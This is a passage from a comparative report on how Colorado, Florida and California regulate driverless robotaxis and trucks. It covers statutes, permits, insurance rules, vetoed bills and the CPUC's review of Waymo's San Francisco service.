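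A permit would in any case give the PUC less control than Hoodline suggested in March, when it reported that state regulators would not approve full commercial service until they had seen how the cars handled ice and snow. The regulators probably could not have insisted on this. Section 42-4-110(6) applies to the PUC as much as to any other state agency, and Colorado doesn't require human taxi drivers to pass a snow test. The PUC can require insurance from Waymo as it does from other carriers, but the 2017 act appears to forbid a special winter driving standard for the Waymo Driver. Waymo opened on 1 September, after an unusually light snow season in which its Denver cars still had people at the wheel.

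### Two vetoed bills on heavy trucks

The legislature has twice tried to put humans back into some driverless vehicles. Both attempts concerned heavy trucks.

House Bill 25-1122 would have required someone with a commercial driver's licence to be aboard and ready to take over whenever a large commercial vehicle was driving itself. If the vehicle carried hazardous materials, that person would have had to sit in the driver's seat. The fine would have been $1,000 for a first offence and $2,000 for a second, doubling each time after that, according to CDLLife's *Colorado Governor vetoes bill to require a CDL holder* (2025). The bill passed the House by 55 to 9 and the Senate by 27 to 8, but Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 May 2025.

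The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had asked two senators to take up the bill. One of them, the Republican Larry Liston, told TSS Colorado that it was a reasonable guideline for "big semi-trucks" and not an attack on technology. Its House sponsor, Sheila Lieder, cited safety and jobs, and noted that the truck maker PACCAR had chosen to put people in the cabs of its test trucks. Carl Smith, legislative director of a railway union that supported the bill, testified that driverless trucks would give the trucking industry an unfair advantage over the railways.

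Skyler McKinley, who works with the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, replied that companies could test elsewhere. Requiring drivers would defeat the purpose of vehicles designed to operate without them. Polis wrote in the veto letter that no other state had such a mandate and that the bill could hold back technology that would make roads safer.

Polis also argued that Colorado already had a safeguard. Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* reports that his letter cited the 2017 law and the task force that evaluates autonomous vehicle safety. This was the weakest part of his case, because a trucking company that considers its system capable of obeying the law does not need the task force's approval. The trucks most likely to go driverless at scale are those whose makers are confident enough to say their systems meet that standard.

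Lieder and Liston's side tried again in 2026 with House Bill 26-1286. An early version (Colorado General Assembly, *HB26-1286*, 2026) would have put the question to voters that November. This would have ruled out a veto, because a Colorado governor cannot veto measures that the legislature refers to the people. The House removed the referral before passing the bill. The final text covered vehicles rated at 26,001 pounds or more and would have expired in 2031, after a State Patrol study of its effects.

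At a Senate hearing on 11 May, listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1286* (2026), the Teamsters, the union federation AFL-CIO and Climate Jobs Colorado spoke for the bill. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association spoke against it, as did CDOT and the State Patrol, the two agencies that approve tests of incapable systems. The association (2026) wrote to the committee that the bill would stop its members from bringing the benefits of the technology to Colorado.

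Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* used robotaxi data to argue against the bill. It cited a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Those cars drove on city streets, so the results are weak evidence of how a loaded truck would behave on a mountain pass.

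The bill passed the House by an even wider margin, 59 to 4, and the Senate again by 27 to 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). Polis vetoed it on 28 May. His office had offered to accept a human driver for oversized loads, school buses and hazardous materials, but the sponsors refused, according to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026). Both chambers had passed the bill with the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but the session had ended by then.

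The bill would not have affected Waymo even if Polis had signed it, because it exempted light-duty vehicles, and Waymo's Ojai weighs far less than 26,001 pounds. The two vetoes are relevant to robotaxis mainly because they suggest how Polis would have treated a robotaxi bill. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) counted at least five vetoes in 2026 in which Polis sided with the technology industry.

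### The argument over robotaxis

No bill passed in 2026 dealt specifically with robotaxis, and no state agency appears to have adopted a rule on them or set up a new task force. The objections came from outside the legislature. The Colorado Independent Drivers Union, which represents ride-hailing drivers, called Waymo "a serious job security threat" in an interview with Westword (2025). Kareem Sawadogo, a driver and one of the union's organisers, listed drivers' tasks that a robotaxi can't do, such as loading luggage and helping wheelchair users into the car. Sawadogo often has to call emergency services for passengers who have passed out drunk, and asked what would happen to them in a car with nobody else in it.

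Frankie Zhu, a roboticist at the Colorado School of Mines, told the Denver Post that driverless city transport was already proving safer than human driving, but that a single point of failure could be catastrophic. Snow can blind a sensor, and the errors then spread through the rest of the system. Amir Behzadan, a civil engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, wanted passengers to have a button to shut the system off, and complained that there had been no public debate.

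Polis answered that robotaxis would improve road safety and give people more ways to get around. CDOT's Kay Kelly told legislators in October 2025 that an autonomous vehicle "doesn't get road rage" or drive drunk, and that the safety data so far were very promising.

The crash data favour Waymo. The Colorado Sun cited a 2026 report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The report's latest figures are from 2024, before Waymo had driven in Denver, so they provide little evidence about the winter problem that Zhu described. They also don't measure whether wheelchair users can get a ride, which was Sawadogo's point.

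That point is now on the legislature's agenda. Doerfler (2026), in *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*, reported on 4 December that legislators were looking at two subjects for the 2027 session: what help riders with disabilities may need to board, and how to ticket a car with no driver. Polis could not run for a third term, so the next governor will decide on any bill that passes.

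## Florida, 2012 to 2026: how the law treats driverless taxi networks

In Florida, Waymo needed no state permit to send out empty cars, carry the public or charge for rides. In 2019 the legislature put driverless taxi networks under the law that governs Uber and Lyft, which requires no operating permit. In Colorado, it is still unclear which carrier permit a robotaxi company needs, because the state's 2017 act deals only with driving. Florida does require a driverless car on a taxi network to have $1 million of liability cover, even when it is empty and waiting for a request.

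### From supervised tests to empty cars

Florida's first law on autonomous vehicles was House Bill 1207 of 2012. The Florida Senate's *CS/HB 1207* (2012) lists Jeff Brandes, then a member of the House, as a sponsor. According to a Florida Senate summary, the bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the House 112 to 0. Florida Trend reported that only Nevada had legalised testing before then.

The act limited testing to people designated by the technology's manufacturers and research organisations linked to accredited educational institutions, according to Justia's *Operation of vehicles equipped with autonomous technology on roads for testing purposes* (2014). A human had to be in the car, and the company had to show $5 million of insurance. As in Nevada, the car needed a way to switch the system on and off, an indicator that it was running and an alert for failures. The act also protected carmakers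 from lawsuits over vehicles that someone else had converted.

The legislature told the Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles (DHSMV) to report by February 2014 on what further law the state needed. The legal article *An Attempt to Control What Controls Itself* argues that this requirement delayed Florida's ambitions, because the state could not present itself to investors or federal grant-makers as a testing ground until the results were available.

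Brandes, by then a state senator, wrote the next set of changes with help from Audi and Google. The changes passed in 2016, again unanimously, as part of a large transport bill. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 7027* (2016) removed the limits on who could test, as well as the requirements for a human in the car and $5 million of insurance. Companies could now use autonomous vehicles for ordinary business as well as for tests. Florida Trend called Florida the first state to allow fully autonomous cars on public roads.

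The version of the law in force after 2016, which appears in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2017), still gave permission to operate an autonomous vehicle to a person with a valid driver's licence. That person could be somewhere else, but the car had to be able to alert them to a failure and stop itself in an emergency. A robotaxi company would probably have needed licensed staff on watch whenever its driverless cars were out.

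House Bill 311 of 2019 removed that requirement and made the driving system the operator. According to a Florida Senate summary, it also exempted driverless cars from some duties that only a human can carry out, such as giving aid after a crash. A separate provision requires anyone who drives a car by remote control to be in the United States and hold an American licence. Waymo doesn't depend on this provision, because its cars drive themselves.

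The 2019 act also defined driverless taxi networks for the first time and gave them their own insurance rule. The legislature has not amended the main section on autonomous vehicles since, so the 2019 wording still applied when Waymo launched in Tampa seven years later.

### The operator and the car

Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes allows a fully autonomous vehicle to operate "regardless of whether a human operator is physically present", and nobody needs a driver's licence to operate one (Florida Senate, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, 2024).

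Florida's traffic code normally defines an operator as a person in actual physical control of a vehicle. Section 316.85(3) makes an exception for an automated driving system, which counts as the operator whenever it is engaged. Neither a passenger in the back seat nor a Waymo employee watching from an office is then the operator. A specialist who switches the system off and takes the wheel becomes the operator. The rule applies only to the traffic code and only "unless the context otherwise requires", so it doesn't settle who pays damages after a crash. It also leaves open how to ticket an automated system.

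The Florida Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes a fully autonomous vehicle as one with a driving system "designed to function without a human operator". The definition depends on what the engineers intended, and it doesn't refer to J3016 or Level 4. How well the car must perform is the subject of another section, 319.145, which sets these requirements for autonomous vehicles registered in Florida:

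- The car must have its manufacturer's federal safety certification and label, where federal law requires them. The label must mention any exemption.
- It must be capable of obeying Florida's traffic laws, whether or not the driving system is engaged.
- If it is fully autonomous, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition when the system fails and can no longer do all the driving.

The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) defines a minimal risk condition as loosely as Nevada's law does. But Florida's law avoids Nevada's drafting error, and its requirement that vehicles be capable of obeying traffic law clearly covers driverless cars. Unlike Colorado's law, it also includes the minimal risk condition in its text.

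Florida requires less evidence than Nevada does. Its four main statutory sections on driverless taxis don't require a declaration under penalty of perjury. The Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles registers the car as it would any other, but those sections give it no power to test or approve the driving system before it goes into use.

Section 319.145 covers only vehicles "registered in this state", so it appears not to apply to a driverless car with out-of-state plates. This is probably an oversight. The legislature closed the gap for remotely driven cars, which must meet the same requirements wherever they are registered. The gap shouldn't matter much for a permanent fleet in Tampa, which would normally have Florida plates.

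### A rideshare company without drivers

Florida law calls a robotaxi service an *on-demand autonomous vehicle network*. This is a passenger network that uses an app or other digital means to connect people with fully autonomous vehicles, "exclusively or in addition to other vehicles". The definition covers Waymo's service, and would also cover an app that offered both robotaxis and cars with human drivers.

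The definition covers both paid and unpaid transport. Waymo's employee rides therefore probably made it a network before it carried members of the public, provided that the employees hailed their cars through the app.

Under section 316.85(4), a network has to follow the state's law on transportation network companies, section 627.748 (Florida Senate, *Transportation network companies*, 2024), except for anything that "reasonably applies only to a human driver". Much of that law therefore doesn't apply to Waymo's driverless cars, including the rules on checking drivers' criminal records, showing riders a photograph of the driver and preventing drivers from working drunk.

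The remaining duties mostly concern customers. The company needs an agent in Florida who can accept legal papers. Its app must show the car's license plate number before the rider gets in, and it must keep a record of each ride for at least a year. It must have a non-discrimination policy and may not charge riders extra because of a disability. But section 627.748 doesn't require it to provide any wheelchair-accessible cars.

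Under Florida law, a transportation network company is neither a common carrier nor a taxi service, which avoids Colorado's uncertainty over carrier permits. The rideshare law also shields companies from some liability for crashes, but only when they neither own the vehicle nor have custody of it. That suits Uber, whose drivers use their own cars, but would be of little use to Waymo, which runs its own fleet.

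### No permit, with or without a fare

Waymo did not have to obtain a state permit or certificate, or file anything about its driving system, before offering driverless rides in Tampa. Sections 316.85 and 319.145 set conditions for the car but no approval procedure. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that no additional permits or licences were needed after the 2016 changes, and the 2019 act didn't introduce any.

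Florida requires no additional permit to charge for driverless rides, and the state's preemption clause bars local governments from requiring a taxi licence. Under section 627.748, the company must disclose the fare, or how it calculates the fare, before the ride begins. If it doesn't show the fare itself, it must offer an estimate. After the ride, it must send a receipt showing the start and end points, the time and distance, and the total fare.

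Every two years, a transportation network company must send Florida's Department of Financial Services an independent accountant's report, and faces a $10,000 fine if the report shows violations. The report's sole purpose is to verify compliance with rules on driver background checks and insurance disclosures, nearly all of which assume that there is a driver. A company with only driverless cars could therefore reasonably argue that the requirement doesn't apply. Even if it applies, the next report is due by 1 January 2027, four months after the Tampa opening, so the requirement could not have delayed the launch.

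### A million dollars from the moment the car logs on

Section 627.749, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2025), requires at least $1 million of primary liability cover for death, injury and property damage. The policy must also include Florida's personal injury protection, which pays some medical costs regardless of fault, and cover for crashes with uninsured drivers. The car's owner or the network may hold the insurance, or they may split it.

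The rule applies while the driving system is engaged and the car is logged on to the network or on a ride. A human rideshare driver needs that much coverage only after accepting a request. The table compares a Tampa robotaxi with an Uber or Lyft car at each stage of a trip.

| Stage | Driverless car: minimum liability cover | Human rideshare driver: minimum liability cover |
|---|---|---|
| Driving empty, logged on, no request yet | $1 million | $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 for all injuries, $25,000 for property |
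| On the way to a rider | $1 million | $1 million |
| Rider aboard, until the last one gets out | $1 million | $1 million |

Suppose the car runs a red light during the first stage and causes the same crash as in the Nevada example, with $300,000 in medical bills and $30,000 in vehicle damage. Leaving aside the injured driver's own no-fault insurance, the robotaxi's policy would cover the whole $330,000. A human rideshare driver's minimum policy would pay $75,000 and leave $255,000 unpaid. In Nevada, an empty robotaxi between rides needs only the ordinary minimum, which would pay $45,000.

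If the car hits someone on the way to a rider, the minimum is still $1 million. That minimum can fall short in the third stage, when a rider is aboard. If a passenger in the robotaxi also had injuries costing $900,000, the total would be $1.23 million, $230,000 more than Florida's minimum. Nevada's $1.5 million minimum for paid rides would cover it.

Florida's special insurance minimum doesn't apply to a car that has logged off, for example to return to its depot, to one that a specialist is driving by hand, or to a test drive outside the network. These trips need only the insurance that Florida would otherwise require for the vehicle. Nevada requires the most insurance during testing, which makes more sense if the least proven cars pose the greatest risk. Florida's rule gives better protection once a service is running, because robotaxis spend a good deal of time empty between customers.

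### The case for a light law and the case against it

One of the legislature's stated aims in section 316.85 is to have uniform rules on autonomous vehicles across the state. Fisher Phillips thought a single standard would help the industry, as Florida's uniform rideshare law had helped Uber and Lyft. A service around Tampa Bay crosses several local boundaries, and needing a separate permit from each city and county would be a nuisance for companies and riders.

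The other aim was to attract the industry. *An Attempt to Control What Controls Itself* describes Brandes as wanting self-driving vehicles on Florida's roads as soon as possible. According to a 2019 Florida Senate staff analysis, the Senate's version of that year's bill also let the state's turnpike operator fund, build and run test facilities.

The unanimous votes of 2012 and 2016 suggest that legislators had few objections. They had also heard from Google, which lobbied for Nevada's first law and then worked on Florida's 2016 changes. The company therefore helped shape the rules in two of the four states where Waymo expanded in 2026.

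Some of the criticism came from outside the legislature. *Responsible Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, by the injury law firm Swope Rodante, cited NHTSA's recommendation that states remain responsible for licensing vehicles, enforcing traffic laws and conducting safety inspections. Florida still licenses vehicles and enforces traffic laws, but it doesn't inspect a driving system before a company uses it.

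Florida's rideshare law requires Uber to check drivers' records and reject anyone with more than three moving violations in the past three years. No similar threshold applies when a driving system replaces the driver. The same number would be absurd for a fleet, which covers more miles in a day than a person does in years. But the legislature could have set a maximum rate per million miles, or required companies to show their crash records before carrying the public, and it did neither.

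### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1469* (2026) would have banned autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers or goods for hire, or operating in interstate commerce, unless a licensed human was aboard, watching the system and ready to take over. The bill would have stopped Waymo's paid driverless service, because commercial robotaxis in Miami, Orlando and Tampa would have needed a driver again. Free rides for employees might have remained legal.

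Representative Nixon filed the bill on 9 January. It went to the House's Government Operations Subcommittee six days later and died there on 13 March without a recorded vote, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1469* (2026). It would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, a week before Waymo announced that it would go driverless in Tampa.

Senator Davis's *SB 1258* (Florida Senate, 2026) was narrower. It would have banned autonomous vehicles from delivering commercial goods to homes or businesses without a licensed human aboard. It would also have required the DHSMV to report on the technology's effects on public safety and transport jobs. The bill would not have affected robotaxis, and it died in committee on the same day.

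The proposal that came closest to becoming law would have protected the companies. Senate Bill 1220, a broad transport package, would have made it a felony to shoot into an autonomous vehicle, occupied or not, or to cause more than $200 of deliberate damage to one, according to a Florida Senate analysis of the version that left committee. The Senate passed the package by 35 to 1 and the House by 87 to 23, but in different forms (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/CS/SB 1220*, 2026). The chambers did not agree on a single text before the session ended.

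Several insurance bills also failed. Senate Bill 632 would have lowered the minimum coverage for the period between accepting a request and picking up the passenger, a change the Miami Herald reported Lyft wanted. A similar bill on rideshare drivers' insurance, the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 1206* (2025), had died the year before. It is not clear that either bill would have changed the minimum for driverless cars, which comes from a separate section. The Florida Senate's *HB 769* would have amended that section as part of a plan to repeal Florida's no-fault insurance system, but it never got out of its first subcommittee.

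None of the transport bills listed in the Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026) changed the rules for driverless operation, though one raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes to the police.

### Tampa, spring to September 2026

Waymo was testing in Tampa by about May 2026. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Hits Summer Break With Coast-to-Coast Expansion* (2026), the site's editor, Zachary Shahan, recalled seeing one of its cars there a couple of months before the July announcement, when news of the tests was already public. Waymo chose to keep specialists behind the wheel during this phase, although Florida law would have allowed empty cars from the first day if they met the conditions in section 319.145.

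The specialists left the cars between 8 July and 1 September, when Waymo's employees became the first passengers. Waymo did not have to wait for a state decision at this stage or the next. It had already launched in Miami and Orlando under the same statute, and its permission to operate there extended to Tampa without a new application.

On 1 September Waymo invited its first public riders. The company said that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Tampa and that it had worked closely with local emergency services beforehand. It also said its service as a whole had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. No Florida agency had to review that figure before the launch.

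In Waymo's announcement, Tampa's mayor, Jane Castor, welcomed the service as another way to get around. Her support was useful publicity, but the city could not have refused the service. If Waymo later adds the Hyundai Ioniq 5 to its Tampa fleet, it will have to register and insure the cars, but it won't need the new certification packet that Nevada requires for a new model.

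## California, 2012 to 2026: permits from two agencies

In California, a company needs one agency's permission to run a car without a driver and another's to carry passengers in it. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars are safe enough for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then judges whether the company has a reasonable plan for protecting its riders, and whether it may charge them. Florida's law allowed Waymo to do all of this without an application. The CPUC alone took eight months to decide on San Francisco, the first California city where Waymo could charge for driverless rides.

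### How the state came to have two regulators

California passed its first law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, a year after Nevada. The law, section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, put the DMV in charge of road safety. A manufacturer must apply to the DMV before operating an autonomous vehicle on a public road, and the DMV must adopt the rules it finds "necessary to ensure the safe operation" of these vehicles, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft ruling. Nevada's legislature gave its DMV a similar duty in 2011 but removed it in 2017. The two departments have such different powers today mainly because California's legislature never removed that duty.

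The statute counts a company that adds a driving system to someone else's car as a manufacturer, so Waymo has to apply even though it doesn't build cars. The DMV issued its first rules, on testing with a driver, in 2014. It added rules on driverless testing and commercial use in 2018 and rewrote the whole set in 2026.

The CPUC already regulated passenger service, which Section 38750 did not address. The CPUC licenses *charter-party carriers*, such as limousine operators. The Public Utilities Code defines them as people who transport others by motor vehicle for compensation. The definition doesn't mention a driver, so it fits a robotaxi company without amendment. Colorado's carrier rules also seem to cover robotaxis by default, but the CPUC has publicly specified which of its permits a robotaxi company needs.

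The industry helped bring the CPUC into regulating autonomous passenger service. The full title of the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018) lists petitions from General Motors and its robotaxi company Cruise, from Lyft, and from two Uber affiliates. All of them wanted the CPUC to change its existing rules on passenger carriers.

A company must get the matching DMV permit before the CPUC will let it carry passengers, and it must keep that permit in good standing. If the DMV suspends the permit, the CPUC's permission stops automatically, as happened to Cruise in October 2023.

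### The DMV's three permits

A company starts with a DMV permit for testing with a driver. A trained test driver sits at the wheel, watches the road, the car and the driving system, and must be ready to take over immediately. The company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or its own funds. The permit is valid statewide, so the DMV does not approve a service area.

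A driverless testing permit lets a company test cars without a test driver inside. The company must also tell the DMV where and in what conditions the cars will drive (their operational design domain), which the DMV publishes. It needs a communication link between each car and its remote staff, and a plan with instructions for police and firefighters on dealing with an empty vehicle. The $5 million requirement stays the same. Both testing permits last two years. The two years start again whenever the DMV approves a change to a driverless testing permit, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules.

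A *deployment permit* covers the use of driverless cars outside testing. It stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The company must again show that it can pay $5 million, in addition to the insurance that any vehicle owner needs.

California therefore requires the same $5 million in cover at every stage, whereas Nevada drops its $5 million requirement once testing ends. In the red-light crash from the Nevada example, California's required cover would pay the whole $330,000, whether the car was being tested, empty between rides or carrying a passenger.

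At all three stages, the DMV can refuse or withdraw permission if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. The deployment rules list "autonomous vehicle testing" that poses such a risk as a ground for suspending a deployment permit, a clause the DMV probably copied from its testing rules.

### When the 2026 rules began, and Waymo's older permit

The DMV published the first draft of its new rules on 25 April 2025. It revised the text in December and again in January, and the last comment period closed on 5 February 2026. The final text, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, has no adoption or effective date, but both must fall after 5 February. Several duties in it begin on 1 July 2026, which suggests the DMV meant to have the rules in force by then.

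Waymo already held a deployment permit when it applied to the CPUC in December 2022, so it qualified for that permit under the 2018 rules. The new rules contain no clause requiring existing permit holders to reapply. They most likely leave Waymo's permit in place and apply to its future conduct and any changes it wants to make.

The older rules almost certainly governed the DMV's approval for San Diego too. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to serve the city, and the DMV has to approve an area before a company can make such a request. The DMV was still taking comments on the new rules that day. Newcomers therefore have to provide the mileage and safety evidence described below, and Waymo will have to provide it for its next changes, but it did not have to for San Diego.

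### What a new applicant has to show

An applicant must certify that it has tested its cars for at least 50,000 miles on public roads in autonomous mode. The miles must cover the entire intended operational design domain, and a robotaxi company must drive them under a driverless testing permit. In 2012, Nevada required a fifth of that mileage and let companies count miles with a person at the wheel.

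Still, 50,000 miles isn't much for a large company. Fifty cars that each drove 100 miles a day would finish in ten days. That distance can expose common faults, such as a car that stops unnecessarily at every roundabout. It is far too short to measure the risk of a fatal crash, because Americans drive tens of millions of miles for each road death.

The company must also submit, for the previous year, its total test miles, the crash reports it sent to the federal regulator NHTSA, its hard-braking events, and every case of a car getting stuck. Hard braking and stuck cars are much more common than serious crashes, so they give the DMV more evidence after only 50,000 miles.

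The main new document is a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with a description of the evidence for each step. It must cover five subjects:

- **Functional safety:** what the car does when a part breaks.
- **Safety of the intended function:** what happens when every part works but the design can't handle the situation, for example if the software takes a plastic bag for a rock.
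- **AI safety:** the particular risks of software that learned from data.
- **Cybersecurity:** protection against hackers.
- **Operational safety:** how the company runs the fleet from day to day.

California's DMV has the same difficulty with technical standards that Nevada's had in 2012. It acknowledges in its statement of reasons that no single overarching standard exists, so it requires each company to name the standards it followed and explain how its evidence meets them. The DMV may then bring in outside experts to review the argument.

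The DMV weakened this requirement after companies commented on the draft. It decided to require only a description of the evidence, because the evidence itself might be "highly technical and voluminous". This gives the DMV much less to read, but a reviewer who sees only the company's description will have trouble spotting a badly designed test. The DMV can ask for more, and the usefulness of the safety case will probably depend on how often it does.

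Much of the rest of the application is self-certification, signed under penalty of perjury. The company certifies that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain, and that the system is designed to obey traffic law except where breaking it would make people safer. It also certifies that each car records sensor data for the 30 seconds before a crash. The company must send local authorities a notice listing the start date, the hours of operation and every public road the cars will use.

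The company must also describe how a car comes to a controlled stop if the driving system fails. The stop includes moving a safe distance out of the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". Nevada's statute arguably lets a stalled robotaxi stay in the middle lane, but in California the company would at least have to explain why the car could not have pulled over.

### How the DMV decides

The DMV must approve a complete application if the company has done enough testing to satisfy the department that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The DMV judges the company's results but is not required to run its own road tests.

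The rules don't define an unreasonable risk, set a maximum crash rate, or specify whether the DMV should compare the system with an average driver, a careful one or another company's robotaxi. This vagueness leaves room for standards to rise as the technology improves, but it also makes decisions hard to predict and hard for outsiders to criticise. The legal difference from Nevada is still large, because California officials can reject a company if they doubt its safety claims, while Nevada officials must accept one that submits complete paperwork.

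The DMV has 30 business days to tell a company that its application is incomplete, and another 30 after it is complete to ask for corrections. An application expires if the company does not correct it within a year. For cars without a driver, the DMV must also publish a notice and wait 30 days before approving an application. The processing fee is $3,275. By comparison, Tesla's testing application in Nevada took nine days.

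### Changes that need a new approval

A company with a deployment permit has to file an amended application, and wait for the answer, before it does any of the following:

- operates in a new area or on a new type of road
- raises the cars' top speed by more than 15 mph
- changes the days or hours of service
- drives in conditions, such as heavy rain, that the permit excluded
- adds a different make or model of vehicle
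- moves the system to a different SAE level

Each amendment needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles in the intended domain. A test driver can be aboard for these miles. If Waymo wants to use the Hyundai Ioniq 5 in San Diego, for example, it will need an amendment.

New software is not on the list of changes that need the DMV's approval. Waymo needs approval to extend its hours, but it can change how its cars handle an unprotected left turn and send the update to its whole Californian fleet without asking first. Software is exempt because companies update it often, sometimes to fix a danger, and a 30-day wait would leave the danger on the road. But the system the DMV approved may have changed considerably a year later.

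### The CPUC's pilot and deployment programmes

The CPUC's 2018 decision created two pilot programmes, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without. Companies could carry the public but could not charge them or let strangers share a ride. When Waymo joined the driverless pilot, a CPUC press release stated that it "may not charge passengers for any rides in test AVs". (AV is short for autonomous vehicle.)

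Two years later, the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) allowed fares by adding a paid version of each programme. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma proposed it in October 2020, and the CPUC adopted it that November.

| CPUC programme | Created | Safety driver | Fares | Shared rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | 2018 | Yes | No | No |
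| Driverless Pilot | 2018 | No | No | No |
| Drivered Deployment | 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless Deployment | 2020 | No | Yes | Yes |

A company may hold several of these permits at once. In early 2023 Waymo held the first three, so in San Francisco it could charge for rides with an employee behind the wheel, but its driverless rides had to be free.

To enter the last programme, a company needs a charter-party permit from the CPUC and a deployment permit from the DMV. Once it has the DMV permit, it must run at least one representative car on California's roads for 30 days. It must also submit a map of its approved area and explain how it will tell riders that the car has no driver and how they can accept or decline the ride.

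The 2020 decision set no targets for safety, wheelchair access or emissions, although all three were among its goals. The CPUC chose to collect reports first and consider targets when the industry was more mature. San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) objected early, filing the *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency and San Francisco County Transportation* to ask the CPUC to rehear the case. In 2021 the CPUC modified the decision but declined to do an environmental review because it considered any effects "far too speculative" to study yet.

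### The passenger safety plan

The *passenger safety plan* is the centre of the CPUC's review. In it, the company says how it will do the work that a taxi driver used to do besides driving. The 2020 decision requires the plan to explain how the company will:

- reduce the risks of riding with no driver in the car
- respond to danger inside or outside it, such as a hostile person blocking the way
- teach riders about the technology and its safety procedures
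- make sure that they can find, enter and leave the right car safely
- let them reach the company during a ride and get a prompt, complete answer
- record and deal with complaints
- make all these measures work for people with disabilities

A company that offers shared rides also has to explain how it will prevent and respond to assaults between passengers.

The CPUC wanted the companies' plans to be public so that outsiders could comment on them and later hold the companies to them. Colorado has no equivalent. Kareem Sawadogo, the Denver driver, asked what would happen to a passenger who passed out drunk in a driverless car. In California, a public plan should contain an answer.

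CPUC staff check that the plan addresses every item and that its measures are reasonable for the service. They don't assess how well the car drives because they consider that the DMV's job, and this division of responsibility caused most of the trouble in San Francisco.

### Two kinds of advice letter

A company applies by *advice letter*, without a full hearing. The CPUC sorts these letters into tiers by who makes the decision.

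A company must file a Tier 3 letter to get its first approval for driverless paid service. Staff review it and draft a resolution, the public comments on the draft, and the commissioners vote at a public meeting. To serve a larger area later, the company updates its passenger safety plan and files a Tier 2 letter, which staff can approve themselves. People may protest either type of letter within 20 days.

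Tier 2 is usually much quicker. On 19 January 2024 Waymo asked to add Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. The city of South San Francisco, San Mateo County, the Los Angeles Department of Transportation, SFCTA and a taxi workers' group protested, while 81 others wrote in support (CPUC, 2024). Staff approved the request on 1 March, six weeks after Waymo filed. Approval of another expansion took just under eight weeks in 2025 (CPUC, 2025).

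The same letters show how much the CPUC has delegated. Waymo got permission to charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles, the state's largest city, without a vote by the commissioners. The process can still be slow. Waymo's fourth letter, for San Diego, took from January to August 2026, according to the CPUC (2026).

### San Francisco, December 2022 to August 2023

Waymo filed its first advice letter on 12 December 2022, asking to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County at any hour, in rain and fog, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph. The DMV had already approved all of this. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC's Application for Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger* (2023) granted the request.

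Protests were originally due by 2 January, but staff extended the deadline by a week because of the holidays, then to 30 January at the request of San Francisco's transport agencies. They received one protest, two letters of concern and 38 letters of support. The supporters included chambers of commerce, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and many groups for blind and disabled people, who hoped the cars would make it easier to get around.

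SFMTA, SFCTA and the Mayor's Office on Disability filed the protest. They had documented driverless cars blocking traffic, though most of the cars were not Waymo's. The city could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or had driven less, because the companies had claimed confidentiality for much of the data they gave the CPUC. The city asked the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour, to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps, and to set performance measures before approving anything.

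Los Angeles wanted uniform standards and live data from the companies. The California Transit Association, which represents public transport operators, reported that driverless cars had held up buses and light rail in San Francisco, affecting hundreds of riders.

Waymo replied that these were objections to policy, which the CPUC had settled in 2020, and that the DMV was responsible for judging where and when a car could drive. CPUC staff largely agreed. They reclassified the city's protest as a response because the agency's rules don't allow a protest to reopen an earlier decision or rest on policy alone.

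In a draft resolution circulated on 11 May 2023, CPUC staff answered the objections anyway. They said the CPUC would neither shrink an area that the DMV had approved nor limit the fleet, because the 2020 decision did not provide for gradual expansion. They called unplanned stops a hazard, particularly near the city's more than 400 light rail crossings without gates or signals, and were concerned about cars that dropped people off more than 18 inches from the kerb. But Waymo's plan included procedures for stops and drop-offs, and the 2020 decision did not require any particular record of past performance.

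Neither agency was going to answer the city's question about traffic. The DMV had judged whether the cars posed an unreasonable risk of injury, and the CPUC was judging how Waymo treated its passengers, so a robotaxi that blocked a bus for 15 minutes without endangering anyone might pass both tests.

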